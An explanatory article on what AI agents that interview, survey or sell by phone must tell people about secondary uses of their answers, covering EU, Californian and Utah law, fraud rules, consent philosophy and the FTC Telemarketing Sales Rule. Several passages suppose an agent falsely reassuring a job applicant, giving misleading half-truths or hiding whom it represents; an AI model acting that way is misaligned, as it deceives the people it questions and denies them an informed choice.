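# What AI agents must tell people about why they are collecting information

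## Why an AI agent's questions can serve more than one purpose

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps. Many agents now do this by talking with people, such as when they interview job applicants, run surveys, make sales calls or answer support lines. People usually assume that the conversation has only its apparent purpose, but the companies behind the agent can also use the answers for other purposes, such as training a speech model, scoring the speaker or selling to them later. Research ethics, privacy law, consumer law and employment law each have rules on what people must be told about such uses, though much of this guidance was written before machines could hold a phone conversation.

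Agents of this kind are already ordinary business software. Fireflies launched voice agents for screening interviews, sales discovery and support in September 2026. *Fireflies launches Voice Agents for screening, sales and support calls* (Stan, 2026) gives the company's own count of more than 40,000 conversations across 2,100 organisations in 97 countries. One customer, WebFX, had run nearly 300 screenings and traced about a third of its new hires to a call with the agent. Orbio AI's customers include the staffing company Adecco and Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC. Its hiring agent has supported more than 20 million conversations, according to the company announcement in Onrec's *Orbio AI scales AI-powered frontline recruitment globally with Twilio* (2026).

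### Who takes part in a call

The respondent is the person who answers the questions. The deployer is the organisation, such as an employer, that uses the agent and sets its instructions. The supplier is the company that provides the agent, or its underlying model, to the deployer. The model is the trained software that produces the agent's words. It is not a party in any legal sense, but the respondent deals with it directly. The information she can get from it about her data depends on what the deployer and the supplier have put into it.

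European law calls the supplier of an AI system its "provider". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an organisation is the "deployer" if it decides what to use the system for and how, even if it has no technical control over it. An employer that rents an agent therefore remains responsible for how it uses the agent. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

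More companies are often involved than the respondent realises. A job seeker who talks to Orbio's agent about a restaurant job is dealing with the restaurant company, with Orbio, and with Twilio, which carries the calls and messages. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a field experiment on 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm, PSG Global Solutions, handled the interviews for positions across 43 client accounts.

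Suppose an AI recruiter phones Ana about a warehouse job. It asks which shifts she can work, what experience she has and what she earned in her last job. Her answers decide whether she advances, and Ana understands that. Advancing in the application is the primary purpose of the call, the task she believes the conversation is for. Three other things happen that nobody mentions to her:

- The supplier keeps the recording to train its speech model.
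- The employer runs software over the audio that scores stress in her voice.
- Her salary history goes into a pay survey, which the employer sells to other companies.

These are secondary purposes, meaning further uses for which someone collects or keeps the information.

The recording is a by-product, since the agent cannot work without processing Ana's speech. The stress score can come from the sound of her answer to any question. The salary question is more troubling, because an employer can fill a warehouse job without knowing what Ana earned before. It may be in the script only for the survey. Ana reasonably assumes that every question bears on the job, and she has no way to tell whether this one does.

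### Kinds of secondary purpose

Most secondary purposes fall into one of six classes, though a single recording can pass through several of them.

- Product improvement and model training. The supplier, or sometimes the deployer, uses conversations to find faults in the agent or to train the next model. Ana's recording belongs here.
- Assessment of the person. A job interview is an assessment already, so in hiring this class covers scoring on traits the applicant does not expect, such as stress. On a customer call it might be an estimate of how likely the caller is to cancel.
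- Marketing. A company that answers a support call learns what the caller owns and what has gone wrong with it, which is useful to anyone hoping to sell a replacement.
- Research. The applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment came for a job. Their interviews, test scores and later employment records also became data for an economics paper, under a data-use agreement with the firm and with approval from the University of Chicago's ethics committee.
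- Sale or sharing. The pay survey is one case. Passing an applicant's profile to another employer would be a second.
- Reporting to authorities. A bank's agent may gather answers that the bank must pass on if they suggest money laundering.

The consequences for the respondent vary a good deal. Assessment and reporting affect Ana directly, and she could lose the job over a bad stress score. Model training probably makes no difference to her application, though it leaves a recording of her voice with a company she may never have heard of. The pay survey is harder to classify because it may never identify her, but its buyers are other employers deciding what to pay people like her. A purpose is material if it would affect whether or how a reasonable respondent answers. The stress score seems to meet that test easily, while model training is more arguable.

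### Identity disclosure and purpose disclosure

Identity disclosure means telling respondents that they are dealing with an AI, while purpose disclosure means telling them what will happen to the information and who will use it. The AI-specific laws most likely to come up for a call like Ana's, those in the European Union, California and Utah, mainly concern identity.

The broadest rule is Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", no later than the first interaction. The rule exempts cases where the artificial nature is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, and systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. The article has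 applied since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's FAQ page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

A natural-sounding voice on the phone would be unlikely to count as obviously artificial, since the guidelines limit that exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Under the guidelines, which are not binding, an agent should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, so Ana should hear that she is talking to an AI calling for the warehouse company. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and the agent must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. But the required notice covers only the fact that the other party is not human and, for agents, whom it is acting for. The European Commission treats the notices required by data protection law, which do cover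 purposes, as a separate obligation with a different objective.

None of this covers the three further uses in Ana's case. Software that analyses her recording after the call falls outside Article 50(1) because it never interacts with her. The European Commission gives the transcription of customer calls for behavioural analysis as an example of a system out of scope. Article 50(3) comes closer, since it requires deployers of emotion recognition systems to tell people that such a system is operating. But as the Commission reads it, the deployer need not give reasons or mention any other purpose the data serves. This may not matter much for the stress score, because the AI Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace and a notice does not make a banned system lawful. Recruitment systems also count as high-risk under the Act, but Stan reports that the obligations for high-risk systems do not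 start until 2 December 2027.

California's bot law is older and much narrower. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. It applies only when the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. A person who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable. *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the law took effect in July 2019 and defines a bot as an automated online account. The law therefore fits a phone call poorly, and Ana's recruiter is not selling her anything or asking for her vote. A bill to amend it, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee on 29 August 2025.

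In Utah, the duty to disclose the use of AI depends largely on whether the respondent asks. The current statute, the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires businesses that use generative AI to interact with someone in connection with a consumer transaction to disclose it if the person makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know. People in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked when the interaction is high-risk, which includes collecting health, financial or biometric data. A business is safe from enforcement of these duties if its agent identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the interaction. Otherwise, each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

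Before the 2025 amendments, the on-request duty applied to business activities generally, including dealings with employees, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It now applies only to consumer transactions, so it probably does not cover a call about a warehouse job. Legislation passed in 2025 also moved the law's automatic repeal from May 2025 to July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

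If all three laws covered Ana's call and everyone complied with them, she would know that the voice was artificial and, under the European guidelines, whom it represented. She would still not know that the supplier was keeping the recording for training, that software was scoring her for stress, or that her old salary was going into a commercial survey. She could ask about those things only if she already suspected them.

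Telling people that they are talking to an AI is still useful. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, the voice agent, named Anna AI, revealed that it was artificial at the start of each interview, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to speak to an AI. When the firm offered other applicants a choice, 78% picked the AI over a human recruiter. People evidently act on this information, some by avoiding the AI and others by choosing it, and at least some would probably act on knowing the purpose of the questions too. The firm also told applicants that a human recruiter would review the conversation and make the hiring decision. This partly disclosed the purpose, since it told applicants who would use their answers and for what.

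A conversation can go well even if the respondent hasn't agreed to every purpose the questions serve. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, lists overstepping consent as one of the faults a fluent conversation can have.

### How an agent differs from a human interviewer

Human recruiters can also collect an answer for one purpose and use it for another. AI agents differ partly in scale. A recruiter who forgets to mention the pay survey leaves one applicant uninformed, but if the deployer leaves it out of the system prompt (the standing instructions that the respondent usually cannot see), the omission is likely to recur in every call. In the revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) describe AI agents as "information-collection technologies" and find that the agents' interviews are more structured and consistent than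 those of human recruiters. That consistency could also help respondents, because a deployer can write a proper notice once and have the agent deliver it to everyone at almost no extra cost.

An AI agent can also leave a fuller record of a conversation than a human interviewer, who remembers part of it and writes down less. The voice agent that Jabarian and Henkel studied converted the applicant's speech into text before it responded, so each call produced a written record that the deployer or supplier only had to keep. Other voice agents respond to the audio directly, but a company can still record the audio and transcribe it later. The difference is only partial, since employers can record human interviews as well, and Jabarian and Henkel had transcripts of both kinds.

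People can also infer things from the record that the respondent never meant to convey. In the human-led interviews, Jabarian and Henkel found that more conversational exchange predicted higher job offer rates, while backchannel cues (such as a listener's "mm-hm") and questions from the applicant predicted lower ones. AI-led interviews had more of the favourable features and fewer of the unfavourable ones, and were slightly more likely to be comprehensive (42% against 39%). In Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian attributes these differences to the AI changing how applicants express information.

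This helps the primary purpose, and applicants in this experiment benefited too, since those assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. It also gives richer material to anyone with a secondary purpose. The evidence is limited to one recruitment provider and entry-level service jobs, and it concerns wording and turn-taking, so it does not establish that software can read stress from a voice. Even if software cannot do this reliably, a wrong score could hurt Ana as much as a right one.

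The remaining difference is the information available to the model. The voice agent in the experiment used speech recognition to turn the applicant's words into text, a large language model to compose a reply, and a text-to-speech system to voice it. None of these components needs to contain information about what happens to the recording afterwards. That information is held elsewhere, in the retention settings, the supplier's contract and the employer's arrangement with the survey's buyers.

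If Ana asks whether anyone will keep the recording, the model can answer only from its training, its system prompt and any documents or tools the deployer has connected. If none of these covers the point, its best answer is "I don't know", but it may confidently reassure her instead. Researchers have tested whether models disclose that they are AI, but that fact is settled before the call begins. What happens to a recording depends on other people's decisions, some of which they may make after the call. A human recruiter may not have this information either, but can ask a colleague and call Ana back.

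## When leaving a purpose unsaid deceives the person answering

Suppose Ana asks the AI recruiter what the company will do with her answers. The agent could falsely reply that the company will use them only to consider her application. It could leave out the word "only", which would make the reply true but still hide the pay survey, the stress score and the supplier's training data. If she never asks, it could say nothing about purposes. Ana might finish any of these calls with the same mistaken belief, but the law treats them very differently, and philosophers disagree about how much the difference matters.

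### Lies, misleading truths and silence

A liar says something he believes is false to get someone else to believe it. A person can also mislead with a true statement chosen to make the listener draw a false conclusion. Staying silent, however, often deceives nobody. For example, the philosopher Tom Dougherty remarks in a footnote that he is concealing his eye colour from his readers without deceiving them about it.

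Silence can still deceive when both sides expect the speaker to mention a fact if it is true. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, gives the example of sexually transmitted disease. If everyone knows that people should disclose an infection, someone who says nothing communicates that they don't have one. Whether the recruiter's silence deceives Ana therefore depends on what applicants can reasonably expect a recruiter to mention. Most would probably assume that an employer asks about their pay to decide whether to hire them and what to offer.

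When an AI agent gives a false answer, it can be hard to say whether anyone lied. The model may wrongly tell Ana that nobody will keep the recording, although no one at the employer or the supplier intended it to. Fraud law does not always require a deliberate lie. The Massachusetts model jury instruction, *Misrepresentation* (2021), also covers a defendant who "recklessly disregarded the statement's falsity". A deployer that lets its agent answer questions about recordings without giving it the facts at least risks this kind of recklessness, though it is uncertain how a court would treat an answer the model improvised.

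### The half-truth rule in fraud law

American courts often take their fraud rules from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under section 529, a true statement is a fraudulent misrepresentation if the speaker knows that it is materially misleading because it leaves something out. In *Kraft v. Lowe*, a seller told a prospective buyer that a house's plumbing was all right. The plumbing worked, but it drained into a septic tank, and the owner would eventually have to pay a substantial sum to connect it to the public sewer. The court reasoned that the seller must have known the buyer would care about the missing connection.

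Section 551 deals with people who fail to disclose something. They are liable only if they had a duty to speak, and the section lists the situations that create one:

- The two sides have a relationship of trust, such as that between a lawyer and a client.
- The speaker has said something partial or ambiguous that will mislead without more information.
- The speaker has learned something that makes an earlier statement misleading.
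- The speaker has learned that the other person is about to rely on a false statement that he did not expect anyone to act on.
- The other person is mistaken about a basic fact of the transaction and, given the relationship or the customs of the trade, would reasonably expect to hear it.

In *Gregory v. Novak*, a dispute over defects in a swimming pool, an Oregon court stated the usual rule. Silence counts as a representation only if there is a duty to speak, but someone who tells a half-truth must disclose the whole truth. Langevoort (2025) describes a similar rule in American securities law, under which a company that says nothing is liable only if it already had a duty to disclose, but a company that chooses to speak must tell the truth.

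Courts differ on how far the duty to speak extends. It depends on the relationship between the parties and on judges' views of fair dealing, according to the legal guide *Negligent Nondisclosure*. Texas generally imposes no duty without a fiduciary or confidential relationship, and its Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected section 551, according to a case note on JD Supra. An employer and a job applicant would not normally have such a relationship. If the recruiter says nothing about purposes, Ana would have to rely on the last item in the list and persuade a court that the reason for a question is a basic fact of a job interview.

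Ana has a better argument if the agent gives a partial answer. Biggs (2011), writing about New Zealand contract law, argues that a half-truth is itself a false statement because the omission makes the words untrue. On this view, Ana only needs to show that the answer was misleading, without establishing any duty to disclose.

In a 2021 case involving the insurer State Farm, a Colorado appeals court considered a statement that named some categories of use for funds and omitted others. The court found the statement misleading because what it said and what it omitted concerned the same subject. The court compared the case to *Kannavos v. Annino* (1969), a Massachusetts decision often quoted for the principle that half-truths can be as actionable as lies. By the same reasoning, an agent that says "we use your answers to assess your application and improve our service" misleads Ana if it leaves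 the pay survey off that list.

A deployer that says nothing about its purposes is therefore safer under fraud law than one that describes them incompletely, so a cautious company might tell its agent to avoid the subject. Data protection law removes part of that advantage where it requires a notice whether or not anyone asks. Fraud law is also a poor remedy for someone in Ana's position, since she would have to prove that she relied on the statement and that this injured her, and the loss from revealing an old salary is hard to quantify. The half-truth rule is probably more useful to a deployer writing the agent's script than to a respondent considering a lawsuit.

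### Which of Ana's undisclosed uses are material

Fraud must concern a material fact, so leaving out a trivial detail doesn't qualify. The Massachusetts instruction requires that the false statement concern a fact important to the plaintiff's decision. Under Section 538 of the Restatement, a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the speaker knows or has reason to know that this particular listener does. When someone is asked for information, the relevant decision includes how to answer as well as whether to take part.

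The stress score is material by any reasonable standard, even if the software is unreliable. If Ana knew about it, she might ask for a written application or a human interviewer, or at least take the call somewhere quiet.

If Ana knew about the pay survey, she would probably continue the interview but might well decline to give her old salary, so the survey is material to that one question. Removing her name from the data might make her less likely to refuse, but she could still object to helping employers set wages.

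Model training is the hardest of the three to classify. Many applicants would give the same answers even if they knew a supplier might use the recording to improve its speech recognition. Others would object to a company keeping a recording of their voice, and a voice actor might object strongly. Section 538 gives a workable answer if Ana says that she doesn't want anyone to keep a recording, because the deployer then has reason to know that the matter is important to her, whatever other applicants think. If she says nothing, the answer depends on how many people would care and how much.

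### Dougherty's argument about deal-breakers

Dougherty would give less weight to what a reasonable person thinks. His paper is about people who lie to get someone to have sex with them, but he relies on general claims about consent. He defines a deal-breaker as a feature that would make someone unwilling to go ahead, all things considered. He argues that if one person deceives another about a deal-breaker, the other has not validly consented.

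In Dougherty's main example, Aisha asks to leave her dog in his apartment. She knows he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him her Chihuahua is a Great Dane, and he gives her the key. Aisha can't defend herself by saying that he agreed to let her dog in. He agreed to a Great Dane, so she has effectively trespassed, whether or not anyone else shares his dislike of Chihuahuas. Dougherty's explanation is that people waive only the rights they intend to waive. Ana intended to give her salary history to an employer that was considering her for a job. If she would have refused to give it to a survey company, then on Dougherty's account an agent that deceives her about the survey does not have her consent to use it for the survey.

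One worry is that almost anything can be a deal-breaker for somebody. In a case Dougherty discusses, Courtney agrees to store Candace's antique skis, and neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney did not validly consent, but he says Candace is blameless because she had no way of knowing about the problem. He also suggests that people with very unusual requirements may have to announce them, such as a man who will sleep only with people born under Pisces.

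Given these replies, the view would not require a deployer to guess every eccentric objection an applicant might have. But an employer that never asked its supplier what happens to recordings could not use Candace's excuse, because it could easily have found out.

Critics think the view still treats too many deceptions as invalidating consent. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and deception*, points out that it applies to every kind of agreement, and finds this troubling because small deceptions do a lot to smooth social life. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, instead argue that in serious cases the deceived person validly consented, but to a different act from the one that took place. They say that linguistic conventions help determine which act a person agreed to, and that white lies don't usually turn an act into a different one. This approach might separate Ana's three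 cases. Selling her salary history looks like a different act from considering her application, while keeping the recording to fix transcription errors is easier to see as part of running the call.

*Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018) argues that deception is wrong because the deceiver interferes with a decision that belongs to someone else. This account fits a scripted agent well, since the deployer chooses in advance which facts every respondent will have when she decides.

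The deal-breaker test can also be too narrow as a guide to what a deployer should disclose. If Ana badly needs work, she might take the call even if she knew about the stress score, in which case the score is not a deal-breaker for her. People in no position to refuse have few deal-breakers, so a duty limited to deal-breakers would give the least information to the applicants with the least bargaining power. Materiality is a better test here because it covers facts that would change how Ana takes part as well as whether she does.

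### What lay people count as consent

Dougherty assumes that deception about something decisive defeats consent. Many legal scholars agree, but most members of the public apparently do not. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, gave American adults short stories in which one person gets another to agree to something by lying about a point the liar knows to be decisive. Participants rated whether the deceived person had consented, usually from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

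In a story about an investigator who lies to a research participant about the purpose of the study, 51 respondents gave an average rating of 72.55. In another, a married man tells a woman who refuses to sleep with married men that he is single. The average rating among 100 respondents was 77.17, and only 12% rated it below 50. Ratings were similarly high for stories about an operation, a police search and a house sale. Sommers repeated five of the scenarios with a nationally representative sample of 252 people and found no significant difference between the scenarios.

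One possible explanation is that participants took "consent" to mean only that the person said yes. Sommers tested this by comparing deception with coercion. Among 111 participants, the average consent rating was 75.70 when a man lied to a woman about being married and 31.35 when he threatened to reveal an embarrassing secret, although the woman went along with him in both stories. In a different experiment, a surgeon performed a foot operation that the patient wanted only if her insurance covered it. The average rating was 42.08 when he lied to get her agreement and 7.71 when he operated after she refused. Participants also thought the surgeon who lied deserved less punishment for operating. People seem to give some moral force to an agreement obtained by deception.

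Sommers's last experiment, with 604 participants, is the most relevant to hidden purposes. In one of its three scenarios, Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students because he wants to spend his time where it will do the most good. In one version, the professor falsely tells him the students will learn something new. In the other, the professor says he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears instead. Participants thought the students' learning mattered more to Brett, but they saw the lie about the body part as more damaging to his consent. The other two scenarios, about a tattoo and a purchase, produced the same pattern.

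Sommers concludes that people ask whether a lie changed the essential nature of the act, and a lie about purpose often leaves the act looking the same. People who reason this way may say that Ana heard a question about her salary and chose to answer it. What counts as essential is still unclear. In a later paper, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) tried two linguistic tests of how people describe actions. The test based on the word "by" predicted judgments of consent, but the test based on the phrase "basically doing" did not.

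These results don't show that deployers may hide their purposes. Participants rated the married man's behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness, so they evidently think a person can consent and still have a serious complaint about dishonesty. The stories also involved outright lies to people who had made their wishes clear. Sommers deliberately excluded omissions, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about an agent that doesn't mention a pay survey. Participants were also judging fictional characters, not saying what they would want to know before answering questions themselves. Sommers argues that popular views can be wrong and that surveys cannot settle what the law should be.

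Sommers suggests that people who think they consented may not complain when they discover they were deceived. One participant said a doctor had lied to him about whether his insurance covered a procedure. He thought he might have grounds for a lawsuit, but he still believed he had consented of his own free will. If many respondents think like this, regulators can't rely on complaints to reveal hidden purposes, so it is more important for the agent to state them before it asks any questions. Research ethics permits some exceptions, but only under specific safeguards.

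### Whether the information belongs in the setting

Under the theory of contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher of information technology Helen Nissenbaum, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting in which people share the information. She describes a flow by the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is passed on. A patient's doctor may send test results to a specialist who is treating the same condition. If the doctor sends the same results to the patient's employer, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow violates the norms of medicine.

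Ana's salary history goes to an employer so that the employer can consider her application. Selling it to other companies changes both the recipient and the terms. Under contextual integrity, which depends on the practices of the setting, this counts against the pay survey even if Ana would have answered anyway. Materiality can give a different answer because it depends on whether knowing the purpose would have changed her decision.

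The two can also differ in the opposite direction, when a purpose would change someone's answers but fits the norms. Suppose the employer plans to ask Ana's former manager whether her account of her experience is accurate. An applicant who had exaggerated would certainly answer differently if she knew that, even though checking references is a normal part of hiring. A bank customer with something to hide would likewise care a great deal that the bank reports suspected money laundering, but such reports fit the norms of banking. A reasonable person might not consider these uses material, but only because she already has a sense of what employers and banks normally do. In practice, the reasonable-person test depends partly on the norms that Nissenbaum studies.

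If the only problem with a purpose is that it is hidden, disclosure solves it. Under contextual integrity, though, a flow of information may still be inappropriate after the agent has described it perfectly. For example, an employer that tells applicants it will sell their salary histories is being honest, but it is still using a job interview to collect commercial data from people who may feel unable to refuse.

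The theory is less helpful where norms have not settled. The stress score helps the employer choose whom to hire, as a human interviewer's impression of nervousness might, but a numerical estimate of an applicant's emotional state is a new type of information that the employer may store and compare across thousands of people. Nissenbaum favors established norms by default, then asks whether a new practice would better serve the values and aims of the setting. The employer must therefore show that the score helps it choose good warehouse workers fairly. People who disagree about what hiring is for will still disagree about whether the score meets that test.

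### The case against a general duty to state purposes

Silence about a further use of people's answers may not deceive those who already expect it. Most people know that employers don't run interviews as a favour, and most have heard that companies keep data. Dougherty accepts that tall tales told in a notorious pickup joint fool none of the regulars. But Ana can suspect that companies profit from data without knowing that this employer is selling this answer. Dougherty also denies that a wrong becomes acceptable by becoming common. If a type of fraud is so widespread that people half expect it, the people it does fool have still not consented.

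Another objection is that an employer has too many motives to disclose. It wants to fill the job, reduce turnover, impress investors and perhaps open a second warehouse, and hearing all this would tire the applicant before the questions began. This is a good argument against disclosing motives but a weaker one against disclosing uses, since the deployer can list what it plans to do with the recording and who will receive it, then tell the applicant the material items. The list may still be long when a supplier has many partners, and a long notice can leave the applicant almost as unaware of an important purpose as no notice would.

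One objection comes from agency law, which covers people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals). A human agent may make a contract without revealing that a principal exists. For example, a developer who wants several neighbouring plots can have an agent buy them in the agent's own name so that the owners don't raise their prices. If the law allows that, it seems odd to require a recruiter to reveal everyone who will benefit from an applicant's answers.

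*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that a human agent who does not identify his principal becomes a party to the contract and is personally liable if the principal doesn't perform. This applies whether the other side knows there is a principal but not who it is (an "unidentified" principal) or has no idea that a principal exists (an "undisclosed" principal). The agent is liable because the other side relied on him, and this liability gives him a reason to say whom he represents.

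An AI agent can't pay damages, and Desai and Riedl note that software does not worry about liability as a person would. A deployer that sends an AI agent to act for a hidden principal could therefore benefit from the secrecy without the usual liability, unless courts hold the deployer or the supplier responsible instead. The rule on undisclosed principals is also only loosely comparable to Ana's call, because it determines who must perform a contract and was never meant to settle what someone may do with information gathered in conversation. Ana gets nothing for the salary figure that goes into the survey, whereas a landowner who sells to a hidden buyer still gets the price she agreed to.

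Even for contracts, the permission to stay silent doesn't extend to lying. Under section 6.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the other side may cancel a contract if the agent falsely said he was not acting for a principal and either the agent or the principal had notice that the other side would not have dealt with that principal. So the buyer of the plots can keep quiet about the developer, but he takes a serious risk if the owner says she will never sell to that developer and he replies that he is buying for himself. A job interview doesn't usually create a contract, so Ana would have nothing to cancel, but the distinction between silence and lying still makes sense for an AI recruiter. If Ana asks whether anyone besides the warehouse company will receive her answers, "no" is a false denial, and the case for commercial secrecy doesn't justify it.

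In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) treat the hidden principal as a design fault in current systems and call it the disclosure problem. In online commerce, payment systems already check a buyer's identity or ability to pay, but an agent may negotiate or make promises before then, and its user may have told it to withhold or lie about whom it represents. They point to bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. A restaurant might welcome an agent that books for a regular customer and refuse one that works for a reseller, but it can't choose unless it knows whom the agent represents.

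Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai observe that honesty in this sense has not so far included telling third parties whom the agent serves. They propose adding this requirement and warn that courts may hold developers liable if they leave it out. Desai and Riedl are fairly optimistic that this can work, because engineers can build disclosure into the software the agent uses, whereas the law can only threaten a human agent who conceals his principal. But their proposal covers only the principal's identity, so an agent could comply fully by telling Ana that it is calling for the warehouse company, without mentioning the survey.

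## What sales and survey rules require at the start of a conversation

Riedl and Desai's proposal would require agents to tell people whom they represent. Since the end of 1995, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has required American sales callers to also disclose early in the call that they are calling to sell something. The FTC has had to decide how early this disclosure must come and how the rule applies when the call has another purpose too. Survey researchers have a related rule of their own because they don't want salespeople posing as researchers.

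### The Telemarketing Sales Rule

Under the FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (1995), anyone who phones a consumer to sell something must promptly and clearly disclose:

- who the seller is
- that the caller wants to sell something
- what kind of product or service is on offer
- if the call offers a prize, that nobody has to buy or pay anything to win.

Congress wrote the duty to state the purpose of a call into the Telemarketing Act of 1994. In 2001 it extended the Act to companies that raise money for charities by phone. These companies must name the charity and say that they are calling to ask for a contribution.

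The Telemarketing Sales Rule makes no exception for AI. According to the FTC's compliance guide, *Who Must Comply with the Amended TSR?*, it makes no difference whether a company uses low-tech equipment or the newest technology. Spoken disclosures must be made at an understandable pace and in the same tone and volume as the sales offer, so a company can't have its AI agent rush through them.

The four items don't include whether the caller is a machine, which is the main concern of the AI laws in Europe, California and Utah. The caller must name the seller, but not the company that makes the calls on the seller's behalf.

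Some organisations, including banks and non-profits, fall outside the rule because the FTC has no jurisdiction over them. Companies that make sales calls for them must still comply. So a bank could run its own sales agent without making these disclosures, but a calling service it hired would have to make them.

### What "promptly" means

When the FTC was drafting the rule, many state law enforcers and consumer groups wanted callers to make the disclosures "at the beginning" of the call. One commenter described how prize promoters talk about cars and cash before they reveal that they are selling something. The US Postal Service warned that leaving "promptly" undefined would encourage shady promoters to exploit the ambiguity. The FTC kept "promptly" and chose not to define it, explaining in the Federal Register (1995) that it wanted to leave sellers some flexibility. But it required callers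 to make the disclosures before conveying any substantive information about a prize, product or service.

Commenters complained again when the FTC amended the rule. In the new version, *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2003), the agency repeated that "promptly" means at once or without delay, and refused to define it more specifically.

The reason for the deadline matters more for AI agents than the exact wording. The FTC explained that early disclosure allows people to decide whether to let a call take up more of their time and privacy. Disclosure just before payment would protect only their money. Interview and survey respondents give up answers instead of money, so by the same reasoning they should hear about a purpose before the first question that serves it.

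The FTC has also resisted making the opening longer. In 2003 it rejected proposals to require callers to give their job title or the seller's telephone number, and fundraisers to reveal that they are paid. It argued, without giving a specific limit, that people can absorb only so many items at the start of a call and that each addition weakens the rest.

### Calls with more than one purpose

A sales call may also include a satisfaction check, a prize draw or market research. Congress already knew that dishonest callers approached people by pretending to conduct a poll. In 1995, the FTC said that a seller that plans to sell in at least some of its calls must make the required disclosures in the first part of the call, before the part that isn't about sales.

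The Federal Register notice gives two examples. In one, a seller phones past customers to ask whether they are satisfied, and plans to give a sales presentation to those who are and end the call with the others. The seller must disclose the sales purpose before asking at length about satisfaction, even though some customers will never hear a pitch. In the other, a seller phones new customers to welcome them and has no plan to sell them anything. If a customer asks what else is available, the seller may answer without having made the disclosures.

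The outcome depends on what the seller planned, and an AI agent can leave good evidence of that. A system prompt that tells the agent to offer an upgrade to anyone who sounds happy is a plan to sell. The case is harder if the deployer only tells its agent to increase revenue and the agent then starts making offers during welcome calls. The company might have had no plan to sell on the first day, but after reading a month of transcripts it would struggle to say it still had none, though the FTC's examples don't settle the point.

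Before the FTC amended the rule in 2003, some sellers asked it to exempt calls to existing customers. The newspaper company Tribune said that newspapers often phone subscribers to check that they are satisfied and then offer them more, such as the weekday paper for someone who takes only the Sunday edition. It worried that the disclosures would put customers off. The FTC refused, reasoning that people need the information even from a business they know. Tribune's worry also weakens its request, because a purpose that puts people off is very likely material.

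The 2003 amendments also added the word "truthfully". State attorneys general had reported telemarketers who described a sales call as a "courtesy call". The FTC's compliance guide now gives that phrase as an example of an untruthful description.

### Sales offers added to a support call

When a customer phones a company for technical support without prompting from the seller, the call is normally outside the rule. But if the company then tries to sell her something, the FTC calls this an "upsell" and treats it as a new sales call. The company must make the disclosures when the upsell begins, except any that would repeat what she has already heard. This applies whether the offer comes from the company she phoned or from another seller.

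Upsells were already very common in 2003. One industry group told the FTC that Americans made 14 billion calls a year to businesses and that 40% of them included an upsell. Some companies argued that a customer who phones a business shouldn't be surprised by an offer. The FTC replied that the seller, not the customer, raises the new offer, and that she first hears its terms on the phone, so to her it is much like an unexpected sales call.

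The same reply applies to secondary purposes in general. A person who contacts a company has agreed to discuss her reason for contacting it, but she hasn't agreed to every other use the company might make of the conversation.

### The Caribbean Cruise Line case

The best-known case of a survey that led into a sales pitch involved billions of automated calls. In March 2015 the FTC and ten states sued Caribbean Cruise Line and several companies that had helped it. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), the calls ran from October 2011 to July 2012 and averaged 12 to 15 million a day.

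People who answered heard a recording of "John from Political Opinions of America", who invited them to take a 30-second survey in return for a free cruise to the Bahamas. After the political questions, they could press 1 to claim the cruise, which connected them to a telemarketer working for Caribbean Cruise Line. The telemarketer told them the cruise would cost $59 per person in port taxes and tried to sell them hotels, excursions and other extras.

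Many of the surveys were real. One of the calling companies, Economic Strategy, offered political action committees millions of free survey calls if they let it add the cruise offer at the beginning and end. Most agreed and typically supplied the questions, though in other cases the callers wrote them. Caribbean Cruise Line paid $2 to $3 for each person who listened to at least 30 seconds of its pitch, and received about 20,000 transferred calls a week.

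The recording mentioned the cruise at the start but described it as a gift from "one of our supporters". The respondent knew that a committee wanted answers to its questions, but nobody told her that a cruise company was paying for the chance to sell to her on the same call.

The defendants had to pay much less than their stated penalties. Caribbean Cruise Line agreed to a civil penalty of $7.73 million, but because the defendants could not pay it all, the FTC suspended part of it on condition that the company paid $500,000. That is at most half of the $1 million to $2 million that, according to the complaint, the company had spent on the leads. Linked Service Solutions, which helped run the calls, and its owners received a $5 million penalty and had to pay $25,000.

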